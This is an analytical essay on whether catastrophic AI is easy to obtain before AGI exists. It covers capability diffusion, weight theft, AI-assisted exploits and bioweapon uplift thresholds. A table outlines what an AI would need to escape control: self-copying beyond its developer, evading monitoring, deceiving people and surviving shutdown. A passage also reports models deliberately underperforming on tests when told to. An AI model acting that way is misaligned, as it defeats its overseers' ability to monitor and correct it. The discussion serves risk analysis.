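# Is the barrier to entry for catastrophic AI low when AGI does not yet exist?

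## What does it mean to call the barrier to catastrophic AI low?

Catastrophic AI is an AI system that can cause mass death or lasting damage to civilisation, or can decisively help a person to cause them. The barrier to entry is the minimum money, computing power, skill, time and secrecy someone would need to obtain such a system. Writers on AI risk borrowed the term from economics, where it means whatever keeps new firms out of a market, to discuss how many people, companies and governments could come to hold catastrophic AI. Some expect a large number, because software is easy to copy and computers keep getting cheaper. Their critics reply that the barrier can hardly be low when such AI does not exist and even the richest laboratories have so far failed to build it.

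The AI in question is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive work, though definitions differ. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0 to 100 per cent on the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the systems of 2025 fall short of that standard because, although they know a great deal, they do badly at basics such as storing long-term memories. Other researchers had already credited GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, with a form of general intelligence, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) traces that dispute.

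A person can get an AI model by training one or by obtaining one that someone else trained. Training means adjusting the model's weights, a vast set of numbers, until the model performs well. The computation this takes is called training compute, and the computation needed to run the finished model is called inference compute. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the American research institute RAND, defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months. That delay is an example of a lag, the time between when a capability first appears and when a wider class of actors gets it. Uplift is how much an AI system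 improves someone's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the other tools they have, such as a search engine.

### The case for "low"

The argument has four premises.

1. Software copies at almost no cost. The expense of building a model ends up in a file of weights. The security researcher Sella Nevo, in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Whoever copies the file pays neither sum.
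2. Computing gets cheaper, so the price of training a model to a given standard falls.
3. Researchers publish their methods, so a newcomer need not rediscover them.
4. Unsafe systems are easier to build than safe ones, because a safe system has to do its work and also meet a further, difficult requirement.

If all four hold, a great many people will be able to have a dangerous system some time after the first one appears, and there may not yet be a safe system to protect everyone else.

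*AGI in a vulnerable world* (Bergal, 2020), written for the research group AI Impacts, describes a situation in which very many people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. Bergal lists conditions that would make this likely. Safe AGI would have to be considerably harder to build, and progress would have to be limited by software rather than computing power. The computing power available to individuals would have to grow quickly, and unsafe AGI would have to be the more straightforward extension of existing techniques. Organisations would also have to be bad at keeping software secret, either because their security was weak or because outsiders went as far as extorting researchers. The title echoes Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some technology might make civilisation's ruin the default outcome.

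The scenario depends heavily on the condition about software. If computing power is the bottleneck, its price keeps most people out, but if the missing piece is a method, thousands of buildings may already contain the necessary hardware when the method leaks. Bergal also named a variant in which somebody builds safe AGI first but cannot use it to defend against the unsafe systems that follow. In the post, Bergal presents these as a class of scenarios and asks readers whether to take them seriously, without asserting that the barrier is low.

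An older and blunter version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to treat AI as a threat to human survival. He circulated a draft in 2006 that Oxford University Press published in 2008 as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. It contains a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point" every eighteen months. The name refers to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

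The line is plainly a quip, and Yudkowsky gives no data or starting value for it. Read literally, the law implies that the threshold has fallen by about 13.5 points since the draft. Test designers scale IQ to a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, so if the threshold was 160 then, about one person in 30,000 would have met it, compared with about one in 1,000 now. A slow, steady fall in the skill required can therefore multiply the number of people who have enough of it.

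Yudkowsky's joke rests on a serious claim, that computing power can substitute for understanding. He describes a minimum level of insight that a researcher needs to build AI, which falls as hardware improves. Natural selection is the limiting case, since it produced intelligence with enormous brute force and no insight. More hardware makes it easier to combine poorly understood techniques until something works. Yudkowsky sees no obvious reason why it should also help make the result safe, which is the basis for the fourth premise. He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, where inspectors can watch for enriched uranium and the plants that make it. Computers are already everywhere, and on this view only a lack of knowledge keeps the world out of danger.

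Of the four premises, the one that researchers publish their methods has held up worst. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. It says the leading developers' advances now spread mainly through leaks, parallel discovery and employees who change jobs. Those routes may be enough, since RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* observes that a brief conversation or a glimpsed screen can convey some of these insights. The premise is therefore now false at the frontier, but methods may well still get out eventually, after a lag that nobody outside the companies can easily measure.

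### The rejoinder

The opposing argument is just as short.

1. AGI does not exist.
2. The laboratories with the most money, computing power and talent are trying to build it, and have not succeeded.
3. Any bad actor, meaning a person, group or state that wants to cause mass harm, has less of these things than the laboratories have.
4. Therefore no bad actor can have AGI, and for now the barrier stands above everybody's reach.

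The objection that AGI does not yet exist deserves more weight than it sometimes gets, because the failure of well-funded people who are trying hard to build it is evidence that it is difficult. The case for "low" lacks this kind of evidence, since it rests on trends. The essay *Red teaming existential risk from AI* makes the related complaint that doomsday scenarios depend on a series of assumptions, beginning with the assumption that anyone can create a superintelligence at all.

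Each step of the argument is open to doubt. Whether AGI is absent depends on the definition, and the test results above describe models more than a year old. The comparison of resources assumes that AGI requires more resources. If it requires a new idea instead, a laboratory's budget is weaker evidence, though laboratories also employ many of the people most likely to have that idea. A large state may also have at least as many resources as a company. Finally, the argument addresses only AGI, while the definition of catastrophic AI covers any system that could decisively help to kill on a vast scale. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* singles out AI-assisted bioweapons and cyberattacks as the near-term dangers, partly because they depend so heavily on software.

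The answer also depends on whether the question is about today or about the time after AGI is built. No bad actor can have AGI today, but that does not show how hard it will be to get the year after someone builds it. Yudkowsky discussed an early form of this objection, that nobody need worry about making AI safe because nobody yet has AI. He called it "misguided or downright suicidal" because people living through technological revolutions do not usually see them coming. But in the same chapter he concedes a good part of the objection. He doubts that AI will be easy to build when someone finally builds it, and he expects the builder to be one of several parties making a tremendous effort.

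### Three barriers

The person who proposed the "law" and the people who reject it can agree about that because "the barrier" has at least three meanings. The barrier for the first builder is what it takes to create a capability that nobody has. The barrier for followers is what it takes to obtain that capability after someone else has created it. The barrier to harmful use is what it takes to cause a catastrophe once someone has a capable system.

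Pilz and colleagues use a simple model to distinguish the first builder from those who follow. In it, an AI model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a threshold, and three actors have large, moderate and very small computing budgets. At first, none of them can train a model with Capability X. As hardware and algorithms improve, the actor with the largest budget crosses the threshold, then the one with the moderate budget, and eventually an individual can afford to do so. Pilz and colleagues call this widening of access the "access effect". The objection that AGI does not yet exist accurately describes the start of this sequence, and the case for calling the barrier "low" accurately describes its end, so the two are compatible. Neither establishes how long the sequence takes or whether it will ever start.

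The basic model assumes that actors use only what they train themselves and that their budgets stay fixed. The authors relax both assumptions. Theft, public release of weights and paid access all let a follower skip the cost of training, while growing budgets and secrecy among leading developers widen the leader's margin. By the time the individual reaches a given capability, the large investor has considerably stronger AI, which might or might not be useful for defence.

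Like the two arguments, the model also covers only the steps up to possessing the AI. Using a copied file to kill a great many people is a further step, and its difficulty depends on who attempts it. The table lists what someone would have to know to say how high the barrier is for each of three actors: a large state, a well-funded company, and ten skilled people with a million dollars.

| Actor | To be the first builder | To follow | To do catastrophic harm |
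|---|---|---|---|
| A large state | Whether money and authority can buy the missing ideas, or only more hardware | Whether its spies can take weights or methods faster than the leader can protect them, and whether it has the chips to run what they bring back | What the system adds to the weapons the state already has, and whether fear of retaliation still restrains it |
| A well-funded company | How far present methods are from AGI, and what the remaining distance costs | How much it can rebuild from publications, hired staff and use of the leader's product | Whether it can tell, before release, that its own system will stay under control |
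| Ten skilled people with $1 million | Whether a cheap route exists that every large laboratory has missed | Whether anyone releases or loses the weights, and whether $1 million pays for enough inference compute | Which steps need materials, laboratory skill and secrecy, and how much uplift the system gives on each |

The bottom row shows how much the barriers can differ. The ten people would have to beat every large laboratory on a tiny fraction of its budget to be first, but if a developer publishes the weights, they may need only a download and some rented machines to follow. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that open-weight releases have "no undo button", so nobody can take the model back after that. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that determined users can secretly remove a model's safety training. *Beyond the Binary* also reports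 no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models so far, but warns against reading that as proof of safety. It is some evidence of safety, but it is also possible that the models were too weak, the remaining steps were too hard, or too few people were willing to try.

### Bad actors and careless ones

How low the barrier is depends on which actors one counts. Bad actors intend mass harm, while careless actors cause it by accident, for instance by building a system that escapes control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts malicious use and loss of control under separate headings, and Martin likewise separates misuse risks from accident risks. Yudkowsky (2006) concludes in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* that if the Earth is destroyed, "it will probably be by mistake," because hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, and even reckless scientists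 and meddling governments need a world in which to pursue their aims.

One reader who replied to Bergal thought it unlikely that many people would ever be able to build AGI before someone had built it. Once a couple of actors could, the reader argued, one of them probably would, and things would then get much better or much worse very quickly. The same reader allowed two exceptions: a large stock of idle hardware combined with poor secrecy, or a ban that held for a while. Another reader supposed that each actor able to build unaligned AGI (AGI whose goals conflict with human interests) has a 1 in 100 chance of doing so, because laws, evidence of danger or ordinary caution restrain the rest. It would then take about a hundred able actors, on average, before one did.

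If each actor independently has a 1 in 100 chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one of *n* actors does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is 2 per cent for two actors, just under 10 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for a hundred. If each actor's chance is 1 in 10, the figure for ten actors is 65 per cent. A third reader doubted the 1 in 100 estimate, having met two people who considered building AGI an important personal goal. One thought it morally good for AGI to make the universe more complex, and the other claimed to be ready to walk over bodies. The reader admitted that two acquaintances are a poor sample, and added that doing the wrong thing by accident seemed even more common.

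The chance that any one actor would cause a catastrophe out of malice is presumably far below 1 in 100, so the barrier to followers would have to fall a long way before the actors able to build such a system included one willing to do so. The rejoinder is therefore strong when the concern is malice. It is much weaker when the concern is carelessness, because anyone who can build the system could be careless, starting with whoever builds it first. The first builder will most likely be a large laboratory or a state, under the competitive pressure that Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, describes as a dangerous race among countries and corporations. Such an actor could cause a catastrophe without planning harm or acting in secret if its system were powerful enough and it mistakenly believed the system was under control.

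Failures caused by carelessness may not be independent. Laboratories that learn from the same papers and hire from one another may share a blind spot, so a hundred of them could all be safe or all be wrong together. Persuading most builders to take care would help somewhat, but Yudkowsky argues in his 2008 chapter that this strategy works only where a single defector cannot do global damage.

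## Does a catastrophic system have to be AGI, and is AGI still absent?

The argument that no bad actor can yet have catastrophic AI assumes that only AGI could cause a catastrophe and that AGI does not exist. The first assumption is weaker, because a person using an AI system can make up for much of what the system cannot do.

### What each route to catastrophe demands

Someone who wants to use AI to cause mass harm can choose the target, raise the money and do the physical work. The system only has to be good at the part this person cannot do, and can be bad at everything else. An AI system that escapes human control would need a wider range of abilities, because no person would be doing the parts it does badly.

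| Part of the work | Attacker with an AI system | AI system acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Aim and plan | The attacker supplies both | It has to pursue a goal for weeks or months and change its plan when something fails |
| Specialist skill | The system fills gaps in the attacker's knowledge | It needs every skill that the plan calls for |
| Computers and money | The attacker rents, buys or steals them | It has to copy itself to machines outside its developer's control and keep them running |
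| Physical work | The attacker does it or hires people | It has to pay, persuade or deceive people, or operate machines |
| Secrecy | The attacker has to hide from suppliers and police | It has to get past its developer's monitoring, then survive efforts to shut it down |

*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, argues that narrow systems are worth worrying about. Its examples are a hostile expert with a powerful biological model, large-scale cyberattacks, and a dirty bomb built by untrained people. AI has so far improved unevenly, and the article predicts that the first society-wide harms will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in the rest. It grants that loss of control does depend on AGI.

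That concession is roughly right, but a system could probably escape without meeting any strict definition of AGI. It could do everything in the table's last column and still be bad at teaching or literary translation. Spreading out of control does not require intelligence either, since computer worms have done it for decades. People have generally been able to stop worms because a worm does not find a new way in once they patch the flaw it uses. A system that could keep adapting while skilled people tried to stop it would need a broad range of abilities, though perhaps not the full human range.

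The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, has measured some of the abilities such a system would need. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, shows that success on simplified self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. Some models could also underperform on purpose when testers told them to. At that point, the institute had no evidence of models trying to do either unprompted. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, still rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low in September 2026. But its *Risk Report* (2026), published a month earlier, lists among the limits of its reasoning that models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes.

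The absence of AGI is therefore a fairly good reason to doubt that an AI system will soon escape human control and overpower everyone, but a poor reason to doubt that one could help a human attacker. Since the rejoinder is mostly about bad actors, its proponents can still argue that such actors lack the resources to build a frontier model, but not that they need AGI.

### Three cases short of AGI

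The 2022 case involved a very narrow system. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina, had a program that proposed new molecules and penalized those likely to be toxic. A Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to speak about how such technology might be misused. To prepare, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their co-authors made the program reward toxicity instead. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reports that it produced 40,000 candidates meeting the team's threshold in less than six hours on the company's own server. They included known chemical warfare agents and new molecules predicted to be more toxic. The computing probably cost very little, and the underlying software resembled readily available open-source tools, but the people using it had long experience in the field.

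King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) states that the experiment produced no physical molecules. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, concludes that the experiment showed how easily a developer can redirect a drug-design model, but did not show that any of the new structures was poisonous. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already had enough of them. This is a strong point about the barrier to entry, because an attacker who wants a nerve agent can already choose from known ones. The main obstacle is making and using one, and a long list of new candidates does not remove it.

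The second case is much harder to dismiss. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on flaws in the Firefox browser that its makers had since fixed. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In another test, on roughly a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview gained full control of ten fully patched programs, and the earlier models gained control of none.

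Mythos Preview also found previously unreported flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Anthropic spent under $20,000 on the thousand runs that turned up this bug and several dozen other findings. The run that found the OpenBSD bug cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model one evening to find a way to run their own code on someone else's machine, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

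The model also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart, but could not turn it into a working exploit. Anthropic had an interest in making its product sound powerful, so outside evidence matters. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the independent research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen security tests and puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

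Those tests mostly measured exploitation, and Epoch AI was less sure about the model's advantage in finding flaws. Among 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to organisations that wanted to secure their software, and more searching finds more bugs even if the model is no better. In curl, a heavily audited code library that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI also cites a start-up's claim that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased.

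In the third case the same model did original mathematics. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message or website is authentic, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had come through two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, reports that Mythos Preview found a symmetry in the mathematics behind HAWK that nobody had exploited, and used it to halve the effective key size. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. A single researcher, a theoretical computer scientist with no expertise in this kind of cryptography, supervised it and mostly gave advice on organising the project.

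The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the next day. Human researchers have also broken candidate standards late in the process, including SIKE, which could be broken in an hour on a laptop. The HAWK result is remarkable mainly because the person in charge needed so little specialist knowledge.

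None of these cases was a catastrophe. Nobody made the molecules, Anthropic reported the software flaws to people who could fix them, and no deployed system relied on HAWK. The cases are evidence of what AI systems can do for someone trying to find dangers before an attacker does. The $20,000 and $100,000 were the costs of using Mythos Preview after a leading laboratory had paid to create it. They show that the barrier to using such a model can be low once a person has access, but they don't show how hard the model was to build.

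Mythos Preview also fits badly into a division between narrow systems and AGI. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train it to break into software. The skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which made it better at both repairing and exploiting flaws. A laboratory trying to build a more capable general model can therefore produce one with dangerous specialist skills, and may discover them only when it tests the model. Knowing that nobody has finished building AGI does little to show which of these skills have already appeared.

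### How far the biology has got

An attacker can test a software exploit by running it, at almost no cost and as often as necessary. A biological weapon is much harder to test, and a model's mistakes can go unnoticed until someone has spent weeks in a laboratory. That may be one reason the evidence for dangerous ability is less dramatic in biology than in software.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns help with making existing weapons, and the higher one, CB-2, concerns help with making new ones. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, describes CB-2 as the point where a model could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy such a weapon.

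Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher. The company applies the CB-1 safeguards, but that does not mean anyone has seen the model take a person all the way to a weapon. The *System Card* also says that Opus 5.5 still has several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold, and that these limit its ability to stand in for scarce human experts.

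In November Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes some of the results behind that decision. People used the model on two demanding research scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria. Most (13 of 16 in one and 14 of 16 in the other) said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without it. Graders thought reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Yet no report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing only superficially relevant research or mistaking small variations on existing work for new ideas.

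These findings are consistent with a system that makes a researcher much faster but doesn't make a poor plan good. Its speed and patient explanation could help more with a known weapon, where other people have already made the difficult choices, than with a novel one, where judgement may well be in short supply. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with people using only the internet, though writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out.

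Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these documents at length, agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2. But he is not convinced that Anthropic's method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened, and he asks what result would have crossed the threshold. MCNAIR points out that the earlier judgement on Mythos 5.1 depended mostly on exercises with human participants, in which the model failed to supply strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated advice. Such exercises are more realistic than a quiz, but they are slow to repeat and their results depend on who takes part. Anthropic updated the threshold for novel weapons in August, so "not CB-2" may not mean the same thing for models it assessed before and after the change.

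Some uses of current AI are already worrying. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the company blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development". That wording does not establish what the scientists intended or how much the models helped them.

### Is AGI still absent?

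Whether AGI is still absent depends on which human abilities a system has to match, and whether it has to match an ordinary person or the most capable people. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as their standard. The physicist Anthony Aguirre sets a higher standard in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable humans. A highly intelligent system can still fall short of this definition because it needs constant supervision or because its abilities are too narrow.

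If AGI required only intelligence, there would be a strong case for calling the best models of 2026 AGI. Researchers at OpenAI used GPT to resolve the unit distance conjecture, a hard problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 resolved the Jacobian Conjecture. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds that the new models solved two open problems in black hole physics and needed only 30 hours to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. Hardly any well-educated adult could do any of these things.

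AI models do less well at ordinary professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded against that standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the findings that mattered. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

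Mathematics suits these systems because the problems are already well defined and a computer can often check the answers. A worker at Epoch AI also has to decide what is worth saying and notice when a first attempt is poor. But a specialised research group presumably hires selectively, and many capable people would also fail its tests. The result is good evidence that the models fall short of Aguirre's standard, but weaker evidence against the claim that they match a well-educated adult. The better-known objection to that claim is that the models have poor long-term memory.

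Anthropic has also compared its models with its own staff. In September it judged Opus 5.5 "far from substituting" for its research scientists and engineers, and its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Mowshowitz disputes the company's later decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automating research. He cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Both sides could be right about the facts, because a tool can nearly double a team's output without being able to replace anyone on it. But if the higher estimates are correct, AI is already helping to close the remaining gap.

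Anyone who accepted the early claims that GPT-4 was generally intelligent should think that AGI has existed for years and that no catastrophe followed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims made for language models, writes in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that even the far more capable Mythos Preview "probably isn't" AGI. He calls the question a red herring because AI does not need to be AGI to cause harm. A sceptic about AGI can therefore accept most of what worries people about Mythos Preview.

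By the definition used here, AGI was probably still absent in December 2026, because the best models did not yet match capable humans at "nearly all" cognitive work. They were better than almost everyone at some of the hardest intellectual work, but still could not reliably do a good researcher's ordinary job unaided. The rejoinder's factual premise therefore holds, but fewer abilities were missing than even a year earlier, and a human user can supply some of them, such as good judgement about the model's work.

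### How long it may stay absent

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, every author thinks AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

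For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) about a different milestone: AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume that it happens this century, so they leave out whatever chance the panel gave to it taking longer.

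Different wording explains part of the gap. "Every" occupation is a strict condition, since a single profession in which people keep an edge would delay the milestone. Replacing AI researchers requires much less. But the AI Futures Project also sees a substantial chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks within about a year, and that sounds at least as hard as beating the 90th percentile of professionals. So the two groups seem to disagree about how fast AI will advance, not only about terms.

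Timing explains some of the difference between the forecasts. The institute polled its panel in April and May, before the HAWK attack, while the AI Futures Project wrote after a run of striking results. The project also relies heavily on an estimate that AI is already accelerating research at one laboratory. If that acceleration continues and compounds, dates in the 2040s look far too late. If it is limited by the need for experiments, chips or the judgement that Epoch AI found lacking, a forecast of 2027 could be many years too early. The earliest of these dates is for a leading laboratory, and followers would take longer.

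## How should a capability that nobody has yet be counted?

Forecasts for AGI and closely related systems range from 2027 to about 2050, so a sceptic can reasonably ask why anyone should count it at all. Nobody has access to it now, and any claim about how easily people will get it later is a guess about something that may never exist. An imaginative writer could make the same kind of guess about any number of other dangers.

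### Mars, turbojets and aliens

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known version of this objection in 2015. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compares the danger of AI turning evil to overpopulation on Mars. People may one day settle the planet, crowd it and die of its pollution, but that could be hundreds of years away, and Ng saw no productive way to work on the problem yet. Higginbotham reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016) that Ng was still using the comparison a year later. Fortune (2023) quotes Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, likening worries about human-level AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented the turbojet yet, and engineers later made it extremely reliable.

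Ng's comparison is weaker now than it was in 2015, when researchers had nothing much like AGI to experiment on. They now have models that write exploits and break signature schemes, so they have something to study even if AGI is decades off. The comparison was also flawed from the start, because a Martian city would fill up over generations, in full view, and its people could begin to worry when it was half full. LeCun's comparison is better, because engineers usually make things safe by building them, watching them fail and fixing them. But a failed jet engine kills at most the people on board and some on the ground, and people who worry about very powerful AI doubt that its early failures would be so limited.

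In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) ask how a forecaster could justify a probability of human extinction from AI to someone who doubts it. An insurer can point to past accidents by similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. The substitutes forecasters have tried, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, are no guide to the chance of losing control of a superintelligence. Astronomers can estimate how often a catastrophic asteroid should strike from the sizes of thousands of smaller ones that have hit, but nobody has a theory of technological progress that would allow a similar calculation.

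That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament that began in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to show on a chart. Participants could earn money by persuading one another, but after months of trying, few had changed their minds.

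A good record on other subjects is not enough to show which forecaster to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. That forecaster would put a one-in-a-million danger at 1 per cent, which is ten thousand times too high. A judge would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure of detecting the difference in their scores under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

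The two writers say that if they announced an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence. Unsupported probabilities are a bigger problem when the predicted harm is extinction, because a large enough loss multiplied by even a flimsy probability seems to justify almost any sacrifice. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God.

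All this is a good argument against quoting a probability of doom as though someone had measured it, but a weaker argument for calling the barrier to entry high. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, because such events happen often enough to test the forecasters. Forecasts of how long rivals will take to match a new model can be tested in the same way. As a reader pointed out beneath the essay, if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's own belief that restricting AI development would increase it. They advise governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

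Developers are spending billions of dollars to build more capable AI, and researchers can test weaker versions of it, neither of which is true of an alien arrival. Those are reasons to take AI more seriously than most dangers a person can imagine, but they don't establish how likely the danger is.

### Easy to get, if it exists

Nobody can buy a medicine that has not been discovered, but a chemist can still predict how hard it would be to copy. Other firms will copy a simple pill cheaply once the patent expires, but they will find it much harder to copy a treatment grown from each patient's own cells. The prediction is about how easy the medicine will be to get if it exists, so a person can believe it while doubting that anyone will ever find the medicine.

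The claim that catastrophic AI will be easy to get is conditional in the same way, since it assumes that someone builds AGI. Evidence for it can come from existing systems, such as how soon rivals matched them or how often thieves took them. This evidence is imperfect, because a laboratory might guard AGI far more closely than it guarded a chatbot, but forecasts of extinction lack evidence of this kind. The absence of AGI bears on the separate question of how likely anyone is ever to build it.

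Ease of access also changes over time, as Pilz and colleagues' access effect illustrates. So even if the barrier is infinitely high this year, that can be a very poor guide to how high it will be in two years.

Bengio's main argument against waiting is that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, while laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up. Before ChatGPT, he writes, most AI researchers, himself included, thought such abilities were decades away. He also rejects the comparison with Pascal's wager, citing a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept that figure, since they think policymakers should ignore surveys that simply add up researchers' opinions. Bengio grants that such numbers cannot determine policy alone, but his argument about timing depends only on the date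 being uncertain and institutions being slow.

### A small model

A little arithmetic shows how these pieces fit together. Let *T* be the number of years until someone builds the first dangerous system, and let *L* be the lag, in years, before small actors can have one. Suppose that small actors then make *N* attempts a year to cause a catastrophe, each with a chance *q* of success. *Nq* is the average number of successes per year. The risk of at least one success within a horizon of *H* years is

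1 − exp(−*Nq*(*H* − *T* − *L*))

once *H* exceeds *T* + *L*, and zero before that. The inner bracket is the number of years during which small actors have the system. The exponential term is the chance that every attempt in those years fails, if successes would otherwise come at random and at a steady average rate. Since nobody knows *T*, the last step is to average the result over its possible values.

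The numbers that follow are invented. The first system has a 30 per cent chance of arriving in 2 years, a 30 per cent chance of arriving in 5 years, a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 10 years, and a 20 per cent chance of never arriving. *Nq* is 0.02, or one success every fifty years on average. This could mean two attempts a year, each with a 1 in 100 chance of success. The horizon is 15 years.

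| First system arrives in | Chance of this | Risk if the lag is 1 year | Risk if the lag is 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 30% | 21.3% (12 years of access) | 9.5% (5 years of access) |
| 5 years | 30% | 16.5% (9 years) | 3.9% (2 years) |
| 10 years | 20% | 7.7% (4 years) | 0 |
| Never | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 12.9% | 4.0% |

Nobody has the system today in either column, yet one risk is about three times the other. Present access alone is therefore not enough to tell which column describes the world.

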